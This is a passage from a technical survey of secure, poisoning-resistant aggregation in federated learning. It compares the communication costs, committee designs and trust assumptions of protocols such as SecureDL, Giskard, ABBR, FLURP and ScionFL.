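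The clients supply the oblivious transfers in a similar way, which takes 16 bytes per bit, or 512 bytes for a 32-bit parameter. A client with a slow connection can let the servers generate these and send about a sixteenth as much data. If a tenth of the clients do so, the total running time rises by 5% and the traffic between the servers by 15%. A client can also let the servers generate all the random values, but if a tenth of the clients do that, the running time and the traffic between the servers both roughly double.

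With the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, clients send a single message and can then disconnect. The message includes a digest of what the servers should send each other, which protects the client's privacy if one server cheats, but not the correctness of the result. In the comparison with Prio, each ELSA server sent 640 MB for 50 clients and 100,000 parameters, but needed 2.7 seconds compared with Prio's 23.3.

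### Traffic per parameter

The following table converts the measured or calculated client traffic to bytes per parameter. The tests of Prio and ELSA used 32-bit entries and did not include the length bound. The other tests used smaller entries, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Protocol | Who checks | What the client takes part in | Bytes sent per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prio | two servers | one message | 591 |
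| PINE | two servers | one message | 8 |
| ELSA | two servers | one message | 516 |
| EIFFeL, 100 clients | the other clients and the server | four rounds after setup | 9,400 |
| RoFL | one server | the rounds of secure aggregation | 286 |
| ACORN, detection only | one server | six messages | 4 |

PINE and ACORN both bring the traffic close to that of unchecked aggregation. PINE avoids public-key operations on every parameter, which suits phones, but it requires two servers that do not collude. ACORN needs only one server, but its clients have to compute for a minute or more and stay online for several rounds.

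### What a limit on size lets through

All these protocols accept an update of permitted length that points in a harmful direction, such as (−1.41, −1.41) in the earlier example, where the bound is 2. If two of the five clients send this update and the other three send (1.0, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0), the mean is (0.04, 0.04) and training practically stops. The median of the same updates is (0.9, 0.9).

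Two attackers out of five is an extreme case, but a small group can also push in the same direction every training round, and some backdoors survive norm bounds this way. Tightening the bound reduces the attackers' influence but also shortens honest updates.

Prio's proofs can check more than an update's length. In EIFFeL, the server can choose any condition that concerns a single update and has public parameters. For example, it could publish a reference update like FLTrust's and require a positive dot product with it. This would exclude (−1.41, −1.41) with very little overhead, because multiplying hidden numbers by public ones needs no communication. But an attacker who knows the reference can choose an update that barely satisfies the condition and is harmful in every other direction. RFLPA instead secret-shares the reference among the clients, who then have to multiply hidden numbers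 together again.

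## Fourth position: no server, only committees of clients

In all the designs so far, a server or a pair of servers still controls the training. Whoever operates it picks the participants and the filter, and sends out the model that clients train. *GISKARD* (Touat, Maouche and colleagues, 2026) calls this a governance bottleneck, because federated learning spreads out the data but leaves the decisions with one operator. The case for removing the server is strongest when the clients are rivals. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of banks that want to train a fraud detector together. If one bank ran the server, it could leave out a competitor's updates, or send out a model built to extract the others' data even from a sum of many updates. Having another bank run a second server helps only if the two don't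 collude.

Without a server, the clients have to run the filter themselves, and the difficulty is how much work this takes as the network grows.

### All clients compute together

*Privacy-Preserving Aggregation for Decentralized Learning with Byzantine-Robustness* (Ghavamipour, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents SecureDL, a protocol in which every client takes part in every step of the filter. Each client judges the others' updates against its own, so the rule resembles FLTrust without a root dataset.

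1. Each client splits its update into n additive shares and distributes them among all n clients.
2. For every pair of clients i and j, all clients together compute shares of the cosine similarity between the two updates and compare it with a threshold. Nobody learns the similarity.
3. If it falls below the threshold, they replace j's update with zeros in i's average. Otherwise they rescale it to the length of i's update.
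4. Client i receives its own filtered average and continues training from there.

An honest client can always trust its own update, so the filter does not need an honest majority. In tests on handwritten digits, SecureDL kept about 94% accuracy when 80% of clients were malicious. But all clients in the tests drew their data from the same distribution, and an honest client's own update would be a much poorer reference if their data differed. The privacy proof allows clients to collude but assumes that they follow the protocol. A single client that disconnects with its additive shares can also stall the training round.

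The amount of communication rules out large networks. For each ordered pair of clients, the similarity takes three multiplications per parameter and the rescaling takes another three. With 30 clients there are 870 ordered pairs, so a model with a million parameters requires 5.2 billion multiplications. Each client sends at least two shares per multiplication, or about 84 GB at 8 bytes per share. With 300 clients, each sends about 100 times as much.

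Ghavamipour and colleagues timed the computation for 3 to 30 clients on a local network. With a small image classifier, the three main steps took 0.3 seconds for 3 clients and 15.9 seconds for 30. These times exclude generating the Beaver triples, which usually accounts for most of the traffic.

### One elected committee

Franzese and colleagues have the clients elect a new committee for each training round. Every client sends shares of its update to the committee members, who run the filter and return the result. To elect the committee, each client draws random bits and sends everyone a commitment to them, which fixes the bits without revealing them. Once all commitments arrive, the clients reveal their bits and feed them into a public hash function, whose output selects the members. A single honest client is enough to make the selection random, because nobody can adapt their bits to anyone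 else's. However, a malicious client can wait to see the others' bits before deciding whether to reveal its own, which lets it choose between two committees if the election goes ahead without its bits.

The committee must be large enough that a random draw almost certainly contains an honest majority. Franzese and colleagues allow a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, which requires 46 members if about a tenth of the clients are malicious. FLTrust requires 121 members, because multiplying Shamir shares in their protocol needs a two-thirds honest committee. Tolerating the loss of 10% of the honest members raises these numbers to 60 and 218.

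The committee's work is light because clients do most of the filter's arithmetic themselves. In one filter, called RSA (robust stochastic aggregation, unrelated to the encryption scheme), a client sends one bit per parameter, indicating whether its local value lies above or below the global one. The committee doesn't have to check how the client computed the bits, because a client with a poisoned local model could have produced any sequence of bits and the filter is designed to withstand that. The committee only verifies that each shared value x is 0 or 1, by testing whether x(1 − x) = 0. To check all the values together, it multiplies these products by random numbers, adds them up and opens one total, which should be zero.

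Franzese and colleagues timed the committee's computation for up to 5,000 clients and found that the time grows in proportion to the number of clients. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, RSA took about 46 seconds of processor time per training round. FLTrust took about six times as long, and a filter that clips each parameter took about 30 times as long as RSA because its clients share 32 bits per parameter.

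These measurements do not include network traffic, which also grows linearly. Under RSA, each committee member receives one share per parameter from every client. At 8 bytes per share and 100,000 parameters, that is 800 MB for 1,000 clients and 800 GB for a million. In a network of a million clients, each client rarely serves on the committee, so its average load over many rounds stays constant. But each of the 46 clients elected in a round would have to handle 800 GB, which a phone cannot do.

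### A tree of committees

Giskard, the protocol of Touat and colleagues, spreads this load over many committees arranged in a tree. The parties first agree on a random seed with a known agreement protocol in which each party's traffic grows only with a power of log n. Each party then uses a public function to compute every party's place in the tree from the seed, without further messages. The parties form the leaves. Each one reports to a base committee, and the base committees report to committees above them, up to a single root committee. Committee size grows in proportion to log n. The parties build the tree once and reuse it in every training round.

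Giskard filters updates with the coordinate-wise median, which it finds by counting instead of sorting. In each search step, the root committee announces a number, the pivot, and each party compares its own value with it in the clear. The party then shares a 1 with its base committee if its value is at or below the pivot and a 0 otherwise. If more than half of the parties report a 1, the median is at or below the pivot.

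1. The base committee checks that each shared value is 0 or 1, replaces invalid ones with 0 and adds up the shares.
2. Each committee passes its hidden subtotal to the committee above it, which adds up the subtotals it receives.
3. The members of the root committee jointly add random noise to the hidden total and open the result. The noise limits what the published counts reveal about any one party.
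4. The root committee keeps the half of the interval that must contain the median, and sends its midpoint down the tree as the next pivot.

To pass on a subtotal without revealing it, a committee must split each of its shares into new shares. In the earlier Shamir example, modulo 101, parties 1 and 2 held 59 and 76 as shares of 42, which they could recover as 2 · 59 − 76. To hand the secret to a new committee, party 1 splits 59 into the shares 64 and 69, and party 2 splits 76 into 87 and 98. The first new member computes 2 · 64 − 87 = 41, and the second computes 2 · 69 − 98 = 40. These are fresh shares of the same secret, since 2 · 41 − 40 = 42.

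The table shows a search without noise for the first parameter of the five clients from the earlier example. The honest values are 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, and the attacker always reports a 1, as a client with the value −9 would. The search covers the range from −2 to 2, and the upper end moves down to the pivot when three or more clients report a 1.

| Step | Pivot | Honest 1s | Count | Remaining interval |
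|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.9375 | 1 | 2 | 0.9375 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.96875 | 1 | 2 | 0.96875 to 1 |

The result is the last midpoint, 0.984, while the true median is 1.0 and the plain mean is −1. An attacker can change its answers from step to step, but each answer shifts the count by at most one. Touat and colleagues prove that, without noise, the result always lies between two honest values near the middle, apart from the rounding error. Here those are the second and third smallest honest values, both 1.0.

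The search also recovers from some mistakes caused by the noise. If the noise in step 2 is −2, the root committee sees a count of 2 instead of 4 and keeps the interval from 1 to 2. The later counts are all 4 or 5, so the interval shrinks towards 1 and the result is 1.016. Noise of +3 in step 1 would be much worse, because the search would continue below zero. The noise therefore has to be small compared with the number of parties.

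### What the tree saves

The load on the busiest party grows much more slowly than the network. If 10% of parties are malicious, that party sends and receives 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million, or 5.1 times as much. Over the same increase in network size, the load grows 572-fold if one committee runs the search and a billion-fold if all parties run it together. A billion-fold increase implies growth with n³, although Touat and colleagues give n² in their summary of the three designs.

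Nobody has run Giskard with a million parties. Touat and colleagues implemented its building blocks, counted how many numbers each one sends, and calculated the traffic from these counts. The table gives the load on the busiest party in a network of a million. The 260 TB is an estimate from their breakdown of the traffic.

| Malicious parties | Giskard | One committee |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 146 GB | 45.3 TB |
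| 10% | 1.99 TB | about 260 TB |
| 20% | 3.09 PB | 44.4 PB |

These figures are for the median of a single parameter, found in ten steps. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters would require about 2 million TB per party in each training round. On a 1 Gbit/s connection, one parameter takes up to 4.4 hours and the whole model about 500 years. Generating the noise accounts for 89.5% of the traffic when 10% of parties are malicious, but even without it the search would take 0.2 TB per parameter. Giskard removes the bottleneck of a single committee, but it is far from practical for training neural networks.

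Giskard runs a separate secure multiplication to check each bit, while the committee of Franzese and colleagues checks many bits by opening one total. Using their check in Giskard would probably save a lot of traffic. Their check is also why the one-committee column overstates the traffic their own filters need.

### Tolerance and assumptions

Giskard tolerates fewer than n/4 malicious parties. The median alone could withstand almost half, but the committees' multiplication protocol requires that fewer than a quarter of each committee be malicious. Ensuring this takes much larger committees as the share of malicious parties in the network approaches a quarter. By the binomial formula, a single committee needs about 270 members if 10% of parties are malicious and about 3,400 if 20% are. The work of generating noise grows with the cube of the committee size, which explains the jump from terabytes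 to petabytes in the table.

The proofs assume that the attacker chose which parties to corrupt before the tree was built. This is a strong assumption for a tree that stays in use throughout training. With a million parties, 10% of them malicious, the root committee has about 350 members, so an attacker who could pick targets after the tree was built would need to corrupt only about 90 of them. Building a new tree for each training round would give such an attacker less time.

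Touat and colleagues also assume a synchronous network, in which every message arrives within a known time. A base committee counts a missing answer as 0, the same answer a party gives when its value lies above the pivot. If a tenth of the parties miss the deadline, the search returns roughly the 56th percentile of the remaining values instead of the median. Finally, each party needs an authenticated key, which somebody has to issue.

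### Accuracy with noise

Clients could also protect themselves without MPC by adding noise to their own updates before sending them. This local noise spreads out the honest updates, making poisoned ones harder to distinguish. Giskard adds noise only to the totals. Touat and colleagues compared the two approaches on handwritten characters with 11,850 parties, 24% of them malicious. They emulated the search and the noise on plain numbers, without running the protocol. Across four attacks at three privacy levels, Giskard was the most accurate in 11 of 12 cases. When attackers reversed the direction of their updates, its accuracy stayed near 91% at all three levels. It was about 56 percentage points ahead of local noise at ε = 10, the strictest of the levels they report in detail, and 3 points ahead at ε = 100. Against an attack designed to defeat the median, it reached 63.1% at ε = 100, compared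 with 16% for the better of the two methods with local noise.

The advantage depends on the size of the model, because the privacy budget has to cover every count in every step of every training round. With the noise formula that Touat and colleagues use, 100 training rounds of ten steps each and ε = 10 give a standard deviation of about 1,800 for 10,000 parameters and 18,000 for a million. The larger figure would swamp any count among 11,850 parties, but it is less than 2% of a network of a million parties.

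The median also works poorly when clients hold very different data. In a test with 100 parties, 25 of them malicious, and no noise, the search was run under the attack designed to defeat the median. When the parties' data were similar, it reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits. When about half of the parties held mostly one digit, accuracy fell to 18%. A more elaborate filter still reached 97%, but it repeatedly estimates the directions in which the updates vary most, which Touat and colleagues consider too demanding for MPC.

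## How much communication filtering needs

The four designs put the traffic on different links. When a few servers run the filter, the traffic flows between data centres and can reach terabytes per training round. When the clients run it, every phone carries a share of the traffic, at least 82.5 MB in RFLPA. A proof that an update stays within a norm bound can take only a few bytes per parameter, while a tree of committees needs terabytes to filter one. In the server-based designs, the security setting affects the traffic far more than whether updates are filtered at all.

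### One filter in six settings

Gehlhar and colleagues measured how much communication filtering needs in 2023. They first tested 13 filters without encryption. Three, including FLAME and FLTrust, kept accuracy within five points of plain averaging without attackers under every attack tested. Of these, they chose FLTrust because it suited MPC best. They then ran FLTrust and plain averaging for 50 training rounds each in MP-SPDZ, an open-source program that implements many MPC protocols. The 30 clients held smartphone motion data from 30 people. The model was a linear classifier that distinguished six activities using 561 measurements, so it had only about 3,400 parameters. A 10 Gbit/s network with a 1 ms round trip connected the servers.

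| Setting | Servers | FLTrust | Averaging | Ratio | Time for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest majority, semi-honest | 3 | 16.25 GB | 0.98 GB | 17 | 0.27 h |
| Honest majority, malicious | 3 | 62.5 GB | 3.87 GB | 16 | 0.49 h |
| Dishonest majority, semi-honest | 2 | 1,279.5 GB | 81.9 GB | 16 | 0.65 h |
| Dishonest majority, semi-honest | 3 | 7,454 GB | 146 GB | 51 | 2.28 h |
| Dishonest majority, malicious | 2 | 19,087 GB | 1,216 GB | 16 | 8.27 h |
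| Dishonest majority, malicious | 3 | 57,191 GB | 3,644 GB | 16 | 17.64 h |

The traffic is roughly the number of operations on hidden values, which depends on the filter, times the traffic per operation. To average, the servers only receive the updates and reveal their sum. For FLTrust, they also multiply each update by the reference and by itself, then rescale every parameter by a hidden factor. These operations are the same in every setting, so the ratio of FLTrust's traffic to that of averaging hardly changes.

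The traffic per operation depends on the number of servers and on whether the protocol must protect against cheating. Three servers using replicated secret sharing send 24 bytes in total to multiply two numbers. Two servers need about 3,100 bytes to make and use a Beaver triple, and tags against cheating add much more. FLTrust therefore takes about 1,200 times as much traffic with two malicious servers as with three semi-honest servers and an honest majority. Even plain averaging between two semi-honest servers takes five times as much traffic as FLTrust between three servers using replicated sharing. An operator who can find a third independent server therefore saves more traffic by adding it than by dropping the filter.

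The one exception to the ratio of 16 is the semi-honest setting with three servers and a dishonest majority. Rounding fixed-point products may explain this exception, because the shortcut that lets two servers round without communicating does not work with three servers.

Rescaling probably also accounts for most of the traffic in the other settings. With replicated servers, computing the trust scores causes almost no traffic if the program uses the shortcut for inner products on replicated shares, yet the ratio is 17. The servers could avoid the per-parameter multiplications by opening the scores, as RFLPA does, but they would then learn how the filter rated each client.

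### Comparing shortened updates

Filters such as Krum and FLAME compare every pair of client updates, which takes about n²d/2 multiplications for n clients and d parameters. The number of pairs is hard to reduce without changing the filter, but the servers don't need all d parameters to estimate the distance between two updates.

ABBR, the faster method of Zhang and colleagues, shortens the clients' models by random projection. Two servers agree on a random seed and expand it into a matrix with d rows and k columns, where each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each server multiplies its shares of every model by this matrix. Because both servers know the matrix, this only requires adding and subtracting their own shares, which takes no communication. They then compute the distances between the projected models, which are only k numbers long.

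For example, if the difference between two updates is (3, 1), the squared distance is 10. The column (+1, +1) turns the difference into 4, whose square is 16, and the column (+1, −1) turns it into 2, whose square is 4. The other two possible columns give the same squares, so the average over all four is 10, the true squared distance. The average over k random columns comes close to this. The projected distances are sums over the columns rather than averages, so they are all k times too large, but this doesn't affect their order.

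To keep the relative error of a squared distance below ε, ABBR chooses

k ≥ (4 + 2η) / (ε² − ε³) · ln n,

where a larger η makes larger errors rarer. The length d does not appear in the formula, so the number of multiplications falls from order n²d to order n² log n. Zhang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and η = 1, and for 32 clients they set k to 2,332. This is the value that the formula gives for 33 vectors, presumably because they also project the current global model. For ResNet-18 with 11.27 million parameters, the 496 distances now take 1.16 million multiplications instead of 5.6 billion.

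The guarantee applies to each pair of clients separately. The probability that a given pair exceeds the 10% error is at most 2/n^(1 + η/2), or 1.1% for 32 clients, so the bound allows about five of the 496 pairs to exceed it. With η = 4, k would be about 4,660, and all pairs would be within 10% at once with a probability of 97%. In practice, errors are smaller than the bound implies, with a standard deviation of at most √(2/k) of the true value, which is 3% here. An error of a few percent can still reverse the order of two clients with similar scores.

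Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a private version of FLAME with ResNet-18 and 32 clients.

| One training round | Full-length models | ABBR |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing traffic | 17,039 GB | 3.54 GB |
| Online traffic | 178 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Preprocessing time | 10,653 s | 126 s |
| Online time | 4,187 s | 7 s |

The total time fell from 14,840 seconds, or about four hours, to 133 seconds. At 3,072 bytes per triple, the 1.16 million multiplications should take 3.3 GB of preprocessing, close to the measured amount. Most of the online traffic comes from opening the new global model, which takes about 0.17 GB.

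Total traffic fell about 4,600-fold but total time fell only 110-fold, because most of the remaining time is local work. Preprocessing traffic was 3.54 GB for each of the three models tested, while preprocessing time rose from 18 seconds with 266,000 parameters to 126 seconds with 11 million. For the largest model, the matrix has 26 billion entries, and both servers have to generate all of them.

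ABBR also keeps its traffic low by revealing the factor by which it shortens each accepted update that is longer than the median. Zhang and colleagues write that hiding this factor would not change their advantage over earlier methods, but the servers would then have to multiply every parameter of every client by a hidden number. With one triple per product, this takes about 1 TB of preprocessing, which is a sixteenth of the traffic without projection but almost 300 times ABBR's traffic. The servers also have to keep the seed of the projection matrix secret until the updates arrive. A client that knew the matrix could add a large harmful vector that the projection turns into zeros, because it reduces 11 million dimensions to 2,332.

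The projection reduces traffic only where multiplications use up triples. Three replicated servers can compute all 496 distances with 12 KB of traffic, so ABBR could reduce only their local computation. The projection also cannot help with the median or the trimmed mean, which need the individual parameters.

### Letting clients do the shortening

*Enhancing Security and Privacy in Federated Learning using Low-Dimensional Update Representation* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents FLURP, a protocol in which clients shorten their own updates. Each client divides its update into windows of 4,096 consecutive parameters and lists the largest absolute value in each. With windows of two, (0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.2) would become (0.8, 0.2). The client secret-shares both the full update and the list of maxima. The servers compare clients by their maxima, then average the full updates of the clients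 they accept.

With 20 clients and a model of 4.9 million parameters, the traffic for computing the distances fell from 14,215 MB to 3.5 MB, and the time fell from 726.5 seconds to 0.4. The client's upload hardly grew, because the maxima add only one number per 4,096 parameters. A maximum is a much cruder summary than a random projection and has no error bound, so Li and colleagues chose the window size by experiment. Windows of 2,048 to 16,384 parameters worked best against the eight attacks they tested.

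The servers cannot tell whether the maxima belong to the update, so a malicious client can send a poisoned update with the maxima of an honest one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have the two servers compute the maxima under MPC. That would take roughly 98 million comparisons, one per parameter and client. At 298 bits each, the figure Li and colleagues give for 32-bit numbers, the comparisons alone would require about 3.7 GB of communication, a quarter of the traffic that FLURP was designed to avoid. In ABBR a client cannot cheat this way, because the servers project the shares themselves.

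### Sending one bit per parameter

Ben-Itzhak, Vargaftik and colleagues, in *ScionFL*, keep all the parameters but send only one bit for each. The client publishes nothing in the clear. It secret-shares the smallest and largest entries of its update, s_min and s_max, and turns each entry x into a 1 with probability

(x − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

and into a 0 otherwise. The receiver reads a 1 as s_max and a 0 as s_min. If the range is −1 to 1, an entry of 0.25 becomes a 1 with probability 0.625, and its expected value is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. Each entry is very inaccurate, but the errors cancel out over many clients. For a model of 11 million parameters, the upload falls from 88 MB for one 64-bit share to 1.4 MB. The other shares come from seeds.

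Bits make the upload small but complicate the servers' work. The clients share the bits with XOR, and the servers have to convert each one to additive shares before adding them up. They also have to multiply each client's bits by that client's hidden range. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues reduce this work with two approximations. One avoids a multiplication for each client by having the servers add up the bits and the ranges separately, multiply the two sums and divide by the number of clients. If two clients have ranges of 2 and 4 and only one sends a 1, the approximation is 1 · 6 / 2 = 3, while the exact sum is 2 if the first client sent the 1 and 4 if the second did. The errors tend to cancel out if a client's range has little to do with its bits.

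The other approximation simplifies the conversion. With three servers, the bit b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃ equals

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 2(b₁b₂ + b₁b₃ + b₂b₃) + 4b₁b₂b₃.

Ben-Itzhak and colleagues replace the middle term, which contains three products, with its average value, −1.5. The result for a single bit can then be as high as 5.5 when it should be 1, but on average it is still 0 for a 0 and 1 for a 1.

The traffic between three servers was calculated for 500 clients that train LeNet, a small image classifier. The servers are semi-honest, and up to two of them may collude.

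| Method | Preprocessing | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 16,113 MB | 28 MB |
| Separate sums | 1,544 MB | 0.6 MB |
| Separate sums and approximate conversion | 938 MB | 0.6 MB |

The total falls from 16.14 GB to 0.94 GB per training round, and almost all of it is preprocessing. In a simulation on handwritten digits, accuracy after 1,000 training rounds was 98.71%, compared with 99.04% for exact aggregation. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with only 40 clients per round, the loss in accuracy was 3.1 points.

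These figures are for averaging without a filter. ScionFL-Aura, the filter that Ben-Itzhak and colleagues add, also suits one-bit updates because the servers can shorten an update by rescaling only s_min and s_max instead of millions of parameters. The filter measures the angle between each update and the average of all updates and discards those that deviate most, so the number of comparisons grows with n, not n² as it would if all pairs were compared. But this average includes the poisoned updates, so a large group of attackers can shift it towards their own. When 20% of 50 clients were malicious, an attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 20% without the filter and by 7.7% to 10.7% with it, depending on how the clients prepared their updates for quantisation.

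### Waiting for messages

Traffic divided by bandwidth accounts for only part of the running time. The 16.25 GB that FLTrust needed with three replicated servers could cross a 10 Gbit/s link in 13 seconds, but the run lasted 16 minutes. The servers spent the rest of the time computing and waiting for each other. The waiting time, or latency, is the number of communication rounds times the network delay.

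In Multi-Krum with 32 clients, for example, the servers can compute all distances in a single round. To find each client's nearest neighbours, they run a sorting network with 15 layers. Each layer takes about six rounds for the comparisons and one to swap the values, which makes 105 rounds. Sorting the 32 scores takes another 105. Opening the list of selected clients and the average adds two, for a total of 213. The servers wait 0.2 seconds if the delay per round is 1 ms, and 21 seconds if it is 100 ms, as between continents.

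Most benchmarks use a delay of 1 ms or less, which hides poor use of parallelism. If a program sorts the 32 lists of distances one after another instead of all at once, the number of rounds rises to 3,468. The servers then wait 3.5 seconds at 1 ms, which is easy to overlook, but almost six minutes at 100 ms.

FLURP combines the comparisons for all clients into one batch, so 32-bit comparisons take five rounds regardless of their number. But within each list, it compares the entries to a chosen entry, the pivot, one at a time, although these comparisons are independent. With 20 clients, the first pass takes 19 comparisons of six rounds each, including one round to open the result. At 100 ms per round, that takes 11 seconds, while a single batch would take 0.6 seconds. Garbled circuits would avoid this delay, but they need more traffic.

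The delay also affects the choice of operators. Two organisations that rent servers in the same data centre can keep it near 1 ms. Placing the servers under different jurisdictions might make collusion less likely, but it usually puts them farther apart, which increases the delay.

### Comparing published figures

ABBR's traffic is 3.54 GB and FLURP's is 3.5 MB, but the two figures don't cover the same things. FLURP's works out at 16 bytes per multiplication, which is exactly what two servers send online with 32-bit shares, so it leaves out the triples. Triples account for almost all of ABBR's figure. ABBR needs 2,332 multiplications per pair of clients and FLURP about 1,200, so by that measure they differ by a factor of two.

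The table below converts some headline figures to bytes per parameter and client in one training round.

| Source | Headline figure | What it covers | Bytes per parameter and client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehlhar and colleagues | 16.25 GB | FLTrust, 50 training rounds, three servers | 3,200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.54 GB | FLAME with ABBR, preprocessing only, two servers | 11 |
| Li and colleagues | 3.5 MB | distances only, online phase only, two servers | 0.04 |
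| Ben-Itzhak and colleagues | 0.94 GB | averaging without a filter, three servers | 25 |
| Yuca and colleagues | 27 MB | averaging without a filter, three servers, clients make the shares | 8 |
| Mai and colleagues | 82.5 MB | FLTrust, upload of one client, no commitments | 52 |

The figures in the last column are still not directly comparable. For filters that compare pairs of updates, the figure grows with the number of clients, and a byte that a phone uploads is a greater burden than one sent between data centres. But the column helps identify figures that are too low or too high to take at face value. FLURP's 0.04 bytes is low because it leaves out most of the protocol. Gehlhar and colleagues' 3,200 bytes is high partly because their model is tiny, which spreads fixed overheads over few parameters, so scaling that figure up to a model of 11 million parameters would be misleading.

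Yuca and colleagues (2026) also used MP-SPDZ but trained a model 500 times larger. They measured averaging without a filter, so their results can confirm the effect of the setting but not the 16-fold increase from filtering. With three servers, the most demanding setting took about 2,700 times as much traffic as the least demanding, compared with 3,700 times for averaging in the 2023 test. Traffic per value was three to eight times lower than in that test, depending on the setting.

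The separate figures for preprocessing and online traffic show that the online figure is misleading on its own. Leaving out preprocessing shrinks the gap between the settings from 2,700-fold to 4.5-fold. Preprocessing can run at night, but the link between the servers still has to carry its traffic for every training round.

Running times depend even more on the set-up. With three semi-honest replicated servers, averaging two updates took 20.5 seconds when clients made the shares and 1,149 seconds when the servers made the masks. Protection against a malicious server raised this to 1,522 seconds, and with ten clients the time rose to 5,804 seconds, more than an hour and a half.

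It also matters whether a figure counts the traffic of one server or all of them. Gehlhar and colleagues do not label theirs, but they are almost certainly totals. In the malicious setting with a dishonest majority, the figure triples when the number of servers rises from two to three. The number of pairs of servers also triples, while the traffic of each server would only double.

Zhang and colleagues give their link speed as 812 Mbit/s, but their measured times fit a link of 812 megabytes per second, eight times as fast. At 812 Mbit/s, sending the 17,039 GB for preprocessing without projection would take 25 hours even if both servers sent at full speed at once, but they measured three hours. ABBR's 3.54 GB would take about 19 seconds at 812 Mbit/s.

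## Which trusted parties the protocols need

Running FLTrust on three servers with an honest majority took about 80 times less traffic than running it on two semi-honest servers, but the three-server setup assumes that no two servers pool their shares. Most large savings in traffic depend on a similar assumption about how some party behaves.

Cryptographers define the security of MPC by comparison with an imaginary trusted party that collects all inputs, computes the function and returns only the output. A protocol is secure if the participants learn no more than they would in that setting. The protocols for filtering updates avoid a single party that sees everything, but they still rely on several trusted parties with smaller roles, which issue keys, supply random numbers or provide clean data.

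### Issuing keys

In RFLPA, clients send each other encrypted shares through the server. Each pair of clients agrees on an encryption key by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each client combines its own secret with the other's public value to get the same key. A malicious server could replace the public values it relays with its own and read every share. Clients therefore sign their messages, and Mai and colleagues assume that a trusted third party gives each client a private signing key and everyone else's public keys.

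*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) proves that secure aggregation cannot withstand a malicious server without a trusted third party. Because all messages pass through the server, it can impersonate every client except one. If the fake clients all send zeros, the sum is the real client's update. In the five-client example, a server that impersonates four clients can read (1.0, 0.9) from the total. Requiring a minimum number of participants doesn't help, because the fake clients count towards it.

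RFLPA's key issuer has more power than it needs. It hands out the private keys, so it knows all of them, and a server that colludes with it can sign in any client's name. Clients could instead generate their own keys and have the issuer certify only the public keys, which takes a few hundred bytes per client. A corrupt issuer could still certify invented clients, or a false key for a real one, but the false certificates would be evidence of its misconduct.

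*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) assumes only that key registration is honest. The server then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the list of public keys in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single value remains. Each key comes with a proof that it belongs to the list behind that value, so the server cannot show different keys to different hospitals. With 70 clients, the most tested, a proof is about seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

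Honest registration is realistic for 70 hospitals, whose staff could compare keys by telephone. With millions of phones, somebody has to decide which ones are real, and for a keyboard app that may be the company that runs the server.

### Supplying Beaver triples

Two servers use up a Beaver triple for every multiplication, and many protocols don't specify where the triples come from. He et al. assume the triples are available and cite a proposal by Nigel Smart and Titouan Tanguy to sell them as a service. *Camel* (2024), a two-server protocol for training with differential privacy, lets a third party generate the triples in advance. Ghavamipour et al. refer to earlier work for the details of generating them.

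A dealer that supplies triples learns nothing on its own, because it never sees the updates or the masked values that the servers open. If it colludes with one server, the two can unmask everything. In the earlier multiplication of 6 by 7 modulo 100, the servers opened e = 48 and the dealer knows a = 58, so the colluders can add these to get 106, which is 6 modulo 100. A dealer can also supply false triples to distort the filter. The servers can detect false triples by using up one triple to check another, but no test can detect whether the dealer has leaked a.

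A dealer saves a lot of traffic. It can give each server a short seed that expands into that server's shares of a and b, and one of the seeds can also produce a share of c. The dealer then sends only the other share of c, which is 8 bytes per triple, compared with 3,072 bytes for oblivious transfer. The saving is even larger for the matrix triple that masks each update only once. The servers expand their shares of the huge matrix A from seeds, and the dealer sends one share of the 32 × 32 matrix AAᵀ, which is 8 KB.

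The table shows the preprocessing traffic for the distances in one Multi-Krum round, with 32 clients and 11 million parameters.

| Source of the triples | One triple per multiplication | One matrix triple |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer between the servers | 17 TB | 6 TB |
| Homomorphic encryption between the servers | not calculated | 180 GB |
| Dealer | 44 GB | 8 KB |

The dealer is effectively a third server, because any two of the three parties can now break privacy by colluding. Three replicated servers also depend on no two colluding, but they need only 12 KB of communication for the distances. Two servers with a dealer still open 5.6 GB of masked updates in the online phase. However, a dealer can finish its work and disconnect before any update exists, and it never holds a share of one. An organisation might therefore be more willing to act as a dealer than as a third server.

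Clients can act as dealers too, as in ELSA, where each client's random numbers mask only its own update. This doesn't work for Krum, which needs the difference between two clients' updates. If client i supplied the masks for gᵢ − gⱼ and colluded with one server, it could unmask the difference and work out gⱼ.

Short correlated seeds can reduce the traffic further. A pseudorandom correlation generator produces two seeds, which two servers expand into long lists of matching random values without communicating. Rathee and colleagues estimate that with such seeds an ELSA client would send less than one bit per oblivious transfer instead of 128. With another construction, the client would send six or seven bits per transfer, but the computation would be much lighter. For a 32-bit parameter, the client would send under 4 bytes with the first construction or 24 to 28 bytes with the second, instead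 of 512.

Seeds for oblivious transfers save less when the servers make their own triples. They remove the 128 bits of security overhead per transfer but not the 64-bit message, so a triple still takes about 1 KB, down from 3 KB. Other generators produce triples directly with very little traffic, but they need more computation and rely on newer hardness assumptions. Either way, someone has to create the seeds. This can be a dealer, a client or the two servers running a small MPC protocol.

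### Servers that never collude

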